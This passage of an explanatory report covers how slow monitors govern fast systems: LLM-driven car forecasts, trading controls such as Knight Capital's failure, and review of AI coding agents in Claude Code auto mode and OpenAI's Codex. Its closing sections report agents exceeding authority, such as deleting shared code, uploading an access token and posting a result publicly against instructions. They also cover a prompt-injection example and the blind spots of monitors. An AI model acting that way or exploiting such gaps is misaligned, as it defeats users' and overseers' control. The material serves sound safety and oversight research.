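$$\text{effective lag} = \text{time taken by the model calls} - \text{horizon}.$$

There are two calls, one to choose the forecast and one to decide how to act on it at each step. The table's third column adds the horizon back to the effective lag to recover the call time. The fourth gives the greatest age a forecast would reach on a real road if its horizon began when it arrived.

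| Horizon | Effective lag | Call time | Greatest age | Mean speed | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 5.1 s | 73.4 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 6.0 s | 70.2 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 8.0 s | 68.7 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 12.0 s | 67.1 km/h | 10 of 10 |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 16.2 s | 50.0 km/h | 10 of 10 |

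The calls took about four seconds at every setting. The effective lag fell because its definition subtracts the horizon, which was larger each time, while the decisions grew older. With a 12-second horizon, the car could be acting on an observation made about 225 metres back, even at its reduced speed, compared with about 103 metres for a one-second horizon.

Effective lag is still useful for checking whether the next forecast can be ready before the current one expires. If each call takes four seconds, the forecast horizon must be at least four seconds. But effective lag measures only how continuously the forecasts cover the drive, so it can't show whether a forecast of the next ten seconds is accurate.

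The collision figures don't show which horizon is safest, because no setting produced a collision. Ten runs are also very few, since a setting with a 10% chance of a crash per run would still complete all ten without one about a third of the time. Qiu and Schotten don't claim that their system is safer than letting a model drive directly, and in their tests GPT-5.4 mini also avoided every collision when it chose each action itself, without forecasts or conditions.

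They conclude that the validity and abort conditions provide most of the safety, since switching off the drift test caused no collisions. However, they didn't test the forecasts with those conditions switched off. In a separate test that replayed forecasts without the second model call, one of ten runs with Qwen3-235B ended in a collision even though the conditions were in force.

The delay seems to have had no effect on the driving. When DeepSeek-v4-flash chose actions directly, it took 20 seconds on average to choose each one. Each run covered 20 seconds of driving, and the model completed all ten without a collision. This is possible only if the simulation paused while the model chose.

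The drop in speed is harder to interpret. Qiu and Schotten see it as a sign that outdated forecasts lead to cautious driving. But the horizon also set how far ahead the software predicted each future, and a longer prediction allows more time for a gap to close. The model may have chosen slower actions because the predicted futures looked more dangerous. Varying the two horizons separately, with traffic that kept moving during the calls, would show which explanation is right.

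### Changes that no condition measures

A condition detects only the changes that someone chose to measure. Suppose the car drives onto ice. On a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the ice allows only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 200 metres. The gap, the time to collision and the lane have not changed, so the forecast still counts as valid under its conditions.

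In Qiu and Schotten's system, the model can choose a simulated future for a reason that it can't turn into an expiry condition. The hazards in these futures include poor visibility, but the conditions can refer only to the gap, the time to collision and the drift score. If the model chooses to keep its speed because the air is clear, it can't make the forecast expire when fog comes down.

Stored plans in AgenticCache have the same weakness. In one of its tasks, the system uses earlier runs to learn limits for each plan on the number of steps taken, objects held, goals completed and rooms visited. None of these limits would show that another robot has already taken the object the plan is about to fetch.

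A language model could easily name a better condition, such as "the road is dry", but the system would have to measure that condition at the speed of control. The time limit is the main protection against changes the system doesn't measure, because it forces a new decision that can take the whole scene into account. Checking the gap to the next car more often therefore doesn't justify a longer time limit on a road that might be icy.

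Adding many strict conditions also makes the car rely on its fallback more often. If the conditions end a forecast after three seconds on average, and the next forecast takes four seconds to arrive, the car spends more than half its time on the fallback.

### Choosing what happens on expiry

When a decision expires before its replacement arrives, the system can stop, switch to a fallback or keep the old decision, and any of these can be the wrong choice.

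Stopping was the wrong response for Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

A fallback worsened a later stage of the AWS outage. AWS automatically tests the machines that distribute network traffic and takes failing ones out of service. That morning, new machines went into service before their network settings had reached them, so they failed tests although they were healthy. The repeated failures and recoveries overloaded the testing system, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of machines. This removed working capacity, and some customers' remaining machines couldn't carry the load, which caused connection errors. Engineers fixed the errors by turning the fallback off. AWS has since decided to limit how much capacity one such switch can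 remove. A similar limit would be sensible for a fallback that acts on a whole fleet of robots.

The program that kept retrying its old address plan shows the danger of keeping a decision, but keeping one was right elsewhere in the same outage. When the leases on AWS's physical servers expired, customers' programs already on them kept running, and only changes such as new launches had to wait. If the servers had shut down instead, the database fault would have stopped those programs too.

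Ang and colleagues' results suggest that even old guidance can be better than none. A car that received guidance once and kept it for the whole run scored 63.71, compared with 62.05 for one that ignored guidance altogether. But the ability to ignore guidance at chosen moments also helped. Without it, their learned network's score fell from 67.28 to 66.71. These figures are for driving advice, and keeping an outdated safety limit could do much more harm.

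For safety limits, what should happen at expiry depends mainly on whether the decision permits or forbids something. If a drone's permission to land expires, the drone shouldn't land until the monitor has checked again. When a ban on entering a smoke-filled corridor reaches its expiry, it should normally stay in force, because the passage of time is no evidence that the smoke has cleared. The exception is a ban that blocks the robot's only way out.

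A fallback that the monitor chose in advance can also go out of date. Slowing down may be a good fallback when a forecast takes effect but dangerous 12 seconds later if a lorry has come up close behind. The system should check the fallback against current measurements while the forecast is still valid, so that it can find another before it needs one.

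## What do trading systems show about slow limits on fast orders?

Trading firms have put slow limits on fast software for decades, and regulators have published detailed accounts of the failures. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, while the people responsible for its risk may check its positions once a minute or once a day. Nearly all the monitors are fixed rules or people, not reasoning models, but the timing problem is the same, and the losses are easier to measure than in robotics.

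### Four layers of control

| Layer | What it limits | When it acts | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | price, size and number of orders, credit used | before each order leaves the firm | a fixed rule |
| Position and loss limits | total holdings and losses | from every order to once a day | risk staff set them, and software or people enforce them |
| Exchange price bands | the price of every trade | at the exchange | a published formula |
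| Kill switch | all orders still waiting to trade | in an emergency | a person or an automatic trigger |

The pre-trade check is a blocking review. It is fast enough for trading because it only compares a few numbers, such as an order's size with the largest size allowed. To enforce a position limit, it also needs a running total of the firm's holdings and its orders that have not yet traded.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls. These must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, that have the wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates. The broker has to review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive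 has to certify them.

In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. After a strategy has traded a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on. Firms also need real-time alerts within five seconds of the event and further checks after trading. They must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately.

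The kill switch is a limited fallback because cancelling orders doesn't undo trades that have already happened. The firm keeps whatever position it has built up and can go on losing money on it. The switch also has to block new orders, or the faulty program will replace the cancelled ones.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident.

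Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

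In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

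The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of 80 of the stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of the other 74, which it had sold without owning. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

Some of Knight's monitors detected the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order.

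The main monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures that morning were inaccurate. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the position was coming from.

Knight's technicians tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made it worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

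Knight's two positions add up to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. The table gives a rough estimate of how much a working limit would have saved, assuming that the position grew steadily and that each monitor could stop the router by itself.

| Monitor | Time to stop after passing $2 million | Position by then |
|---|---|---|
| Check on every order | none | $2 million |
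| Alert after five seconds that stops trading | 5 s | about $14 million |
| Reasoning model that takes 20 seconds, with reviews back to back | up to 40 s | about $100 million |
| What happened | about 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

Knight's final loss was about 7% of its position. At that rate, a 20-second monitor would have limited the loss to about $7 million, and probably less, since a smaller position would have moved prices less. Even a slow monitor would have prevented most of the damage if it had been connected to the router. A faster PMON would not have helped much, because staff saw the position early and still didn't stop the orders.

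The fault could also have been detected without sophisticated judgement. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have revealed millions of child orders from 212 parent orders. Knight had a price limit on orders, but it didn't apply to those that arrived before the market opened, as these had.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a simpler case of stale data. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to produce quotes on Monday morning. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but it did not build a way to detect whether its other systems were using stale data. In 2013 the firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the August losses. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under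 the market access rule.

### A limit that updates itself

A firm's own limits can't protect the market from other firms' mistakes, so US exchanges also restrict how far a share price can move in a short time. They do this through the limit up-limit down plan, which they designed after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 and which took effect in 2013. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the plan's current text.

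The plan sets a lower and an upper price for each stock and forbids trades outside that range. Both prices are a fixed percentage away from a *reference price*, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. For stocks above $3, the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the percentage as 5% for the largest companies and many funds, and 10% for most others. A large company's stock with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The percentages for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

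The exchanges' data processor uses an event-triggered update with a minimum period between changes. It recalculates the average continuously, but changes the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the old reference price has been in force for at least 30 seconds.

When the lowest asking price falls to the lower band and nobody buys, the stock enters a *limit state*. The processor then stops updating the bands. If, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their orders, normal trading continues with new bands. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then tries to restart it. The same process applies in reverse at the upper band.

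Suppose that a stock has traded at $25 for some time and then starts to fall steadily, with trades spread evenly over time. If the price falls by r dollars a minute, then t minutes later, for the first five minutes, the average is

$$25 - \frac{r\,t^2}{10}.$$

The average falls slowly at first because most of the trades in it were made at the old price. The table shows when the price reaches the lower band.

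| Speed of fall | Time to reach the band | Price at that point |
|---|---|---|
| $3.75 a minute | 20 seconds | $23.75 |
| $0.50 a minute | 3 minutes | $23.51 |
| $0.25 a minute | not within 10 minutes | – |

In the fastest case, the average has moved by less than 0.2% when the price reaches the band, so the limit has not changed. If no buyers appear, trading pauses 35 seconds after the fall began. In the slowest case, the stock falls 10% in ten minutes without a pause, because the band keeps moving down ahead of the price.

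The plan therefore limits the speed of a price change rather than its size, and it can do so only because the reference price is old. With steady trading, the trades in the reference price are on average two and a half minutes old. A reference price equal to the latest trade would hardly restrict anything. This constraint is unusual because some age makes it useful. But since the bands limit only speed, they would not necessarily have stopped Knight, whose trades moved prices over 45 minutes.

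The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses in 2025. About nine in ten limit states ended without a pause, so the 15-second wait seems to be a good filter. But the figures don't show how many of the pauses were needed, because that depends on what prices would have done without them.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The plan's hardest test came on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. SEC staff analysed the morning in a research note, and Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints their summary. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large companies, opened 5.2% below Friday's close. By 9:35 it was down 7.8%, and by 9:40 it had risen above its opening price.

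A separate rule halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. A 7% fall would have stopped all trading for 15 minutes, but the official index fell by only 5.2%, so no halt followed. The index normally uses prices only from the exchange where each stock is listed, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. The index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest. The value of SPY's holdings, calculated from current trades, was down by as much as 8%.

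The circuit breaker therefore relied on an index in which some prices were three days old. The New York exchange opens some stocks by hand, particularly on volatile days, so the index is most likely to be out of date on the mornings when the breaker matters most. It is less clear whether a halt would have helped. Prices had begun to recover within ten minutes, and a halt would have delayed the recovery along with any further fall.

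The bands on individual stocks had the opposite problem, triggering 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

Some of the repetition came from the rules for reopening. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, allowed a fund to reopen only within a narrow range of prices. The SEC staff found that this limit slowed the funds' recovery and may have caused further delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. But the rules weren't the only cause. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that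 pauses followed a surge in trading when too few people were willing to take the other side.

In July 2016 the exchanges changed how the plan sets the day's first reference price for a stock that had no trade in its opening auction. That price had been halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, which was often misleading because those offers can be far apart and lopsided early in the morning. The plan now uses the previous day's closing price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after the change. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, but a fall that large suggests that an accurate price from the previous afternoon was a better basis for the limit than a poor one from that morning.

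MarketWatch's *You will soon be able to trade stocks almost all day long* (2026) reports that Nasdaq and NYSE Arca are due to begin overnight trading on the night of Sunday 6 December 2026. A new set of price bands is due to start that night. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the lower band 20% below the regular session's official close or the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper band 20% above whichever is higher. The bands will not move between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., and reaching one will not trigger an automatic pause.

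The exchanges chose two prices because the close may be stale by the evening. Suppose a stock closes at $50 and is trading at $40 by 7:45 after the company reports bad results. A lower band based on the close alone would stop the stock from falling below $40 all night, but with both prices it can trade between $32 and $60. The looser limit protects against staleness at the start of the night, but the bands will not change if news arrives at midnight. If the bands get in the way, the exchange can halt the stock, but the halt lasts until the night session ends. The exchanges expect the bands to affect only about one stock or fund a night, and they plan to replace them with moving bands after studying the first months of trading.

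### What a stale quote costs

Price bands restrict other people's orders, but a trader's own offer to buy or sell at a stated price can also become stale if the market moves before the trader updates it. If news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.05, an offer to sell at $10.01 is stale, and whoever accepts it first gains four cents at the seller's expense.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, show that stale prices cost the firms that post them money even if everyone is equally fast. In their model, one of N identical trading firms posts prices and the others watch for stale ones. When news makes a price stale, the firm that posted it tries to cancel the offer while the others try to accept it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the posting firm has only a 1 in N chance of cancelling in time.

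That firm has to recover its losses from ordinary investors, through the gap between its buying and selling prices. Let h be half of that gap, which is what each investor pays per share. If investors arrive at rate λ_i, and news that moves the price by J arrives at rate λ_n, then for moves of a fixed size larger than h, the gap settles where

$$\lambda_i\,h = \lambda_n\,(J-h).$$

With nine investors and one five-cent move per minute, h is half a cent. The equation does not include the firms' speed. If all the firms become ten times faster, each firm's chance of winning the race stays the same, so investors still pay half a cent.

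Budish and colleagues' data fit this prediction. They compared SPY in New York with S&P 500 futures in Chicago, whose prices should move together. In 2005 a typical price gap lasted 97 milliseconds before someone exploited it, and by 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds. But the profit from each gap hardly changed, and the total averaged about $75 million a year. They propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in batches, say every tenth of a second, so that firms compete on price instead of speed.

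*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races directly. Ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel, so the study used records of every message to the London Stock Exchange. The 100 largest stocks averaged about one race per minute each. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about a fifth of all trading. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

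The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price change. Together, though, the races cost about 0.005% of the value of all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. If other stock markets were similar, the worldwide total would be about $5 billion a year.

The main reply is that these figures measure only the harm from fast trading. Automated firms also made trading cheaper than it was when people set prices by hand, and that saving could easily exceed 50 pence on £10,000. This is a good argument against banning fast traders but a weaker one against batch auctions, which would keep automated trading and remove only the reward for being first.

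The races show that a slow monitor should not set prices directly. Suppose a reasoning model set a stock's selling price, working continuously and taking 20 seconds per answer. If a relevant change arrived once a minute, the price would be out of date about 39% of the time, according to the formula for outdated constraints, and other firms need only microseconds to take advantage. The model could still decide how many shares to offer or how wide a gap to leave, while a simple program cancels the offer as soon as a related price moves.

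### Language models that advise a trading policy

In *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025), Benhenda tests this division of labour with language models that read financial news and produce a risk assessment and a trading recommendation for each stock. A policy trained by trial and error then chooses daily trades in Nasdaq-100 companies. Its training gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and the risk assessments adjust how severe those outcomes appear. The assessments influence the policy but don't bind it, so they are closer to a planner's advice than to a constraint.

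Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, give the language model the broader role of writing the overall strategy, while a trained policy picks individual trades. The guided policies had better returns and lower risk than policies trained without guidance.

Both tests are weak evidence about supervision because they used historical prices, which don't react to the policy's orders, and because simulated time stops while the language model runs. The language models may also have learned from text written after the events in the test. The news in Benhenda's data ends in 2023, while the models date from late 2024, so a model could rate a company as risky because its training data covered the company's later troubles. A live trial, or a test on news from after the model's training, would avoid this problem.

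A delay of 20 seconds or even several minutes makes little difference to daily trades. A faster policy would need the structure that Knight lacked, in which the model changes a limit and a check on every order enforces it. Risk staff could set a fixed ceiling and let the model lower the limit below that ceiling. Then a mistake by the model could reduce the firm's profit but couldn't expose it to more risk than the staff had accepted.

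Lowering a limit can still do damage if the policy's holdings already exceed the new limit. Suppose the policy holds $8 million of shares and the model cuts its limit from $10 million to $5 million after alarming news. If the policy must comply at once, it has to sell $3 million of shares into a falling market, perhaps alongside other firms whose models have responded to the same news. A safer design would have the new limit block further purchases immediately and let a separate rule set the pace of any sales.

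US regulators have so far applied their existing rules to such systems. FINRA, which oversees US brokers under the SEC, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and that their decisions can be hard to trace. Rule 15c3-5 makes no exception for limits set by a language model, so the broker would still need automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches the market.

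## How are an AI agent's actions reviewed before or after they run?

A broker can check an order with a fixed rule because an order is mostly numbers. An AI coding agent's commands are harder to judge. Deleting a folder may be routine cleanup or may destroy a month of work, depending on what the folder contains and what the user asked for. Judging that takes a person or another language model, and either may need several seconds. But a coding agent, unlike a drone, can usually wait without harm. Developers can therefore use blocking review for actions that could do serious damage and let the agent carry out the rest without waiting.

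### Which actions have to wait

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention. Users could switch the requests off, but then nothing would catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic staff had seen it delete shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and upload an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

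In *auto mode*, a language model does the approving. It doesn't review everything:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do commands that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would let the agent run any program.
- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can inspect them later through version control, the software that records a project's history.
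- Everything else waits for the reviewer, including most system commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the design. In a quick first check, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. Otherwise the same model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before it decides. Sinha and colleagues' drone also runs its slow judgement only after an alarm, but here one model does both the quick check and the slow judgement.

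If the reviewer blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. A needless block therefore usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in.

### Why more reasoning didn't reduce both kinds of error

A reviewer's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its *false negative rate* is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Anthropic measured both in March 2026, using its own data.

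| Test | Quick check alone | With the reasoning check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions from staff use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed (52 real cases of an overeager agent) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An *overeager* agent tries to help but does more than the user authorised. Adding the reasoning check more than doubled the misses in cases of overeager behaviour.

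Part of the explanation is the order of the checks. The reasoning check examines only what the quick check has blocked, so it can release an action but can never block one that has already passed. However well it reasons, false positives can only fall and misses can only rise. If the quick check catches a share s of harmful actions, and the reasoning check then releases a share r of those, the system misses

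$$1 - s\,(1-r).$$

With s at 93.4%, a miss rate of 17% means that r was about 11%. The reasoning check released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it, so it was distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones fairly well. But every harmful action it released became a miss.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. The reviewer also relies on signs of consent to clear harmless actions, so thinking for longer gives it more chances to find both good and bad reasons to approve. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

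Applying the reasoning check to every action might catch some of what the quick check misses, but every action would then have to wait for it. To illustrate Anthropic's choice, suppose that one in 1,000 reviewed actions is harmful. Over 10,000 actions, the reasoning check prevents about 810 needless blocks but lets through about one more harmful action. That tradeoff may be acceptable for someone writing a draft program but not for someone changing a hospital's database.

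The 17% is also uncertain because it represents nine of only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes any harmful action that nobody noticed.

### What the reviewer doesn't know

Auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade it to approve something it should block. It also doesn't receive *tool results*, which are the contents of the files and web pages the agent reads and the output of its commands. This protects it from *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to do so. The reviewer, which hasn't read the file,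 sees a command to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned and blocks it.

Anthropic's tests also gave some support for the choice. The reviewer did worse on the overeager cases when it received the explanations and the tool results. When it received only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

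The disadvantage is that the reviewer knows little about the current state of the user's files and systems. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder is empty or holds the only copy of someone's work. In Anthropic's example, the agent acts on a computing job whose name the user never gave, and the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. The reviewer's information about the system comes from the user's messages and may be hours old, even if the reviewer answers quickly.

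Anthropic later supplied some of the missing facts. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewer now receives the current status of the repository, the folder whose history the version control software keeps, before a command that could discard unrecorded work. One such command, `git reset --hard`, returns files to their last recorded version, so it destroys nothing unless the status shows edits made since then. The system also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since sending code to a colleague and publishing it can involve almost identical commands. Because these facts are short and specific, they give an attacker much less room to plant instructions than a whole web page would.

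Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, provided some evidence that the extra facts help. Over two weeks, it inserted simulated attacks into real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that had succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the repository and clearer rules about data. Apollo then tried a set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic published no matching figure for false positives, so some of the gain may have come from making the reviewer stricter rather than better informed.

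Even a fresh status report describes the repository before the command runs, and events can still overtake the approval.

### Reviewing only what leaves the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs permission for anything else, including internet access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI moved the decision whether to grant permission from the user to a separate agent. At the time, this reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning.

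In a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox without review. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review examined them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

Limiting review to the boundary also saves time. If each review took five seconds, reviewing 720 of the 10,000 actions would add an hour, and reviewing all of them would add almost 14 hours.

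Auto-review rarely interrupted in the snapshot, but some of the 713 actions it approved may have been harmful, so the snapshot doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. OpenAI tested that separately, largely on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as moving data without permission or weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases of three kinds: running an attacker's code, exposing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included other categories, such as destructive deletions, the rate fell to 90.2%, though OpenAI considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

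The 90.3% and auto mode's 83% don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because each company tested its own product on different cases, and synthetic cases may be easier than real ones. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at understanding what the user wanted. A better model can therefore reduce both missed risks and unnecessary blocks, whereas a second check that can only release blocked actions can reduce only the latter.

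Auto-review's main limitation is that it judges only requests to leave the sandbox. If the agent ruins files in the folder it is allowed to edit, no request reaches the reviewer.

### Do people catch more?

A person who reads every command carefully might do better than either reviewer, but few people read that carefully in practice. Anthropic tested this by paying 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

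The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Combined with Anthropic's figures for how often the two disagreed, these totals give the full comparison.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, less than half their overall rate, so they tended to notice the ones it was already blocking.

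The testers' attention also declined during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users also approve most requests to run individual commands (97%), but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before it starts work. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject some for reasons unrelated to safety.

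Without automatic review, an agent's commands would often run unreviewed, because many users avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let almost any command run without approval. Trębacz and colleagues also found such rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff.

Anthropic, which sells auto mode, designed the study. The testers had no stake in the code, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the 89% probably overstates how well auto mode would do on subtler ones. The result also doesn't show that auto mode beats an engineer who is carefully checking changes to an important system, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions themselves for such changes.

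Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

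Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no reviewer, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much auto mode helped. The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

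### Letting the agent continue

Auto mode uses some non-blocking review. When an agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, the reviewer checks the assignment first and can refuse it. When the helper finishes, the reviewer reads everything the helper did. Those actions have already happened, so if the reviewer finds a problem, it can only attach a warning to the results.

OpenAI relies much more heavily on this kind of review for the agents its own staff use. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking was monitoring 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. It received the full record of each session, including the tool results and the agent's written reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The agents did not wait for these reviews, and an agent that acts every five seconds can take another 360 actions in that time.

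A half-hour delay matters less for some harms than for others. If an agent exposes a password, someone can change it, perhaps before anyone misuses it, but removing something the agent has published may achieve little. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that found a faster way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. It had been told to report the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it posted the result on GitHub, the public code-sharing site where the contest's rules asked for entries. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cited it.

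The model had spent an hour trying to make that post, so a reviewer reading the session as it developed would have had time to intervene, even if each reading took several minutes.

### Single actions and whole sessions

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused its use of the model and built a monitor that follows the whole session. If the agent seems to be working around a limit, the monitor can pause it and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false.

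Reading the whole session helps because acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent moves the old backups to a temporary folder, which is easy to reverse. An hour later it empties the temporary folder, which is routine. A reviewer that checks each command alone could reasonably allow both, and the backups would be gone. Auto mode's reviewer has a list of the earlier commands and might make the connection, but its task is still to judge the latest command, whereas OpenAI's session monitor checks what the actions are leading to.

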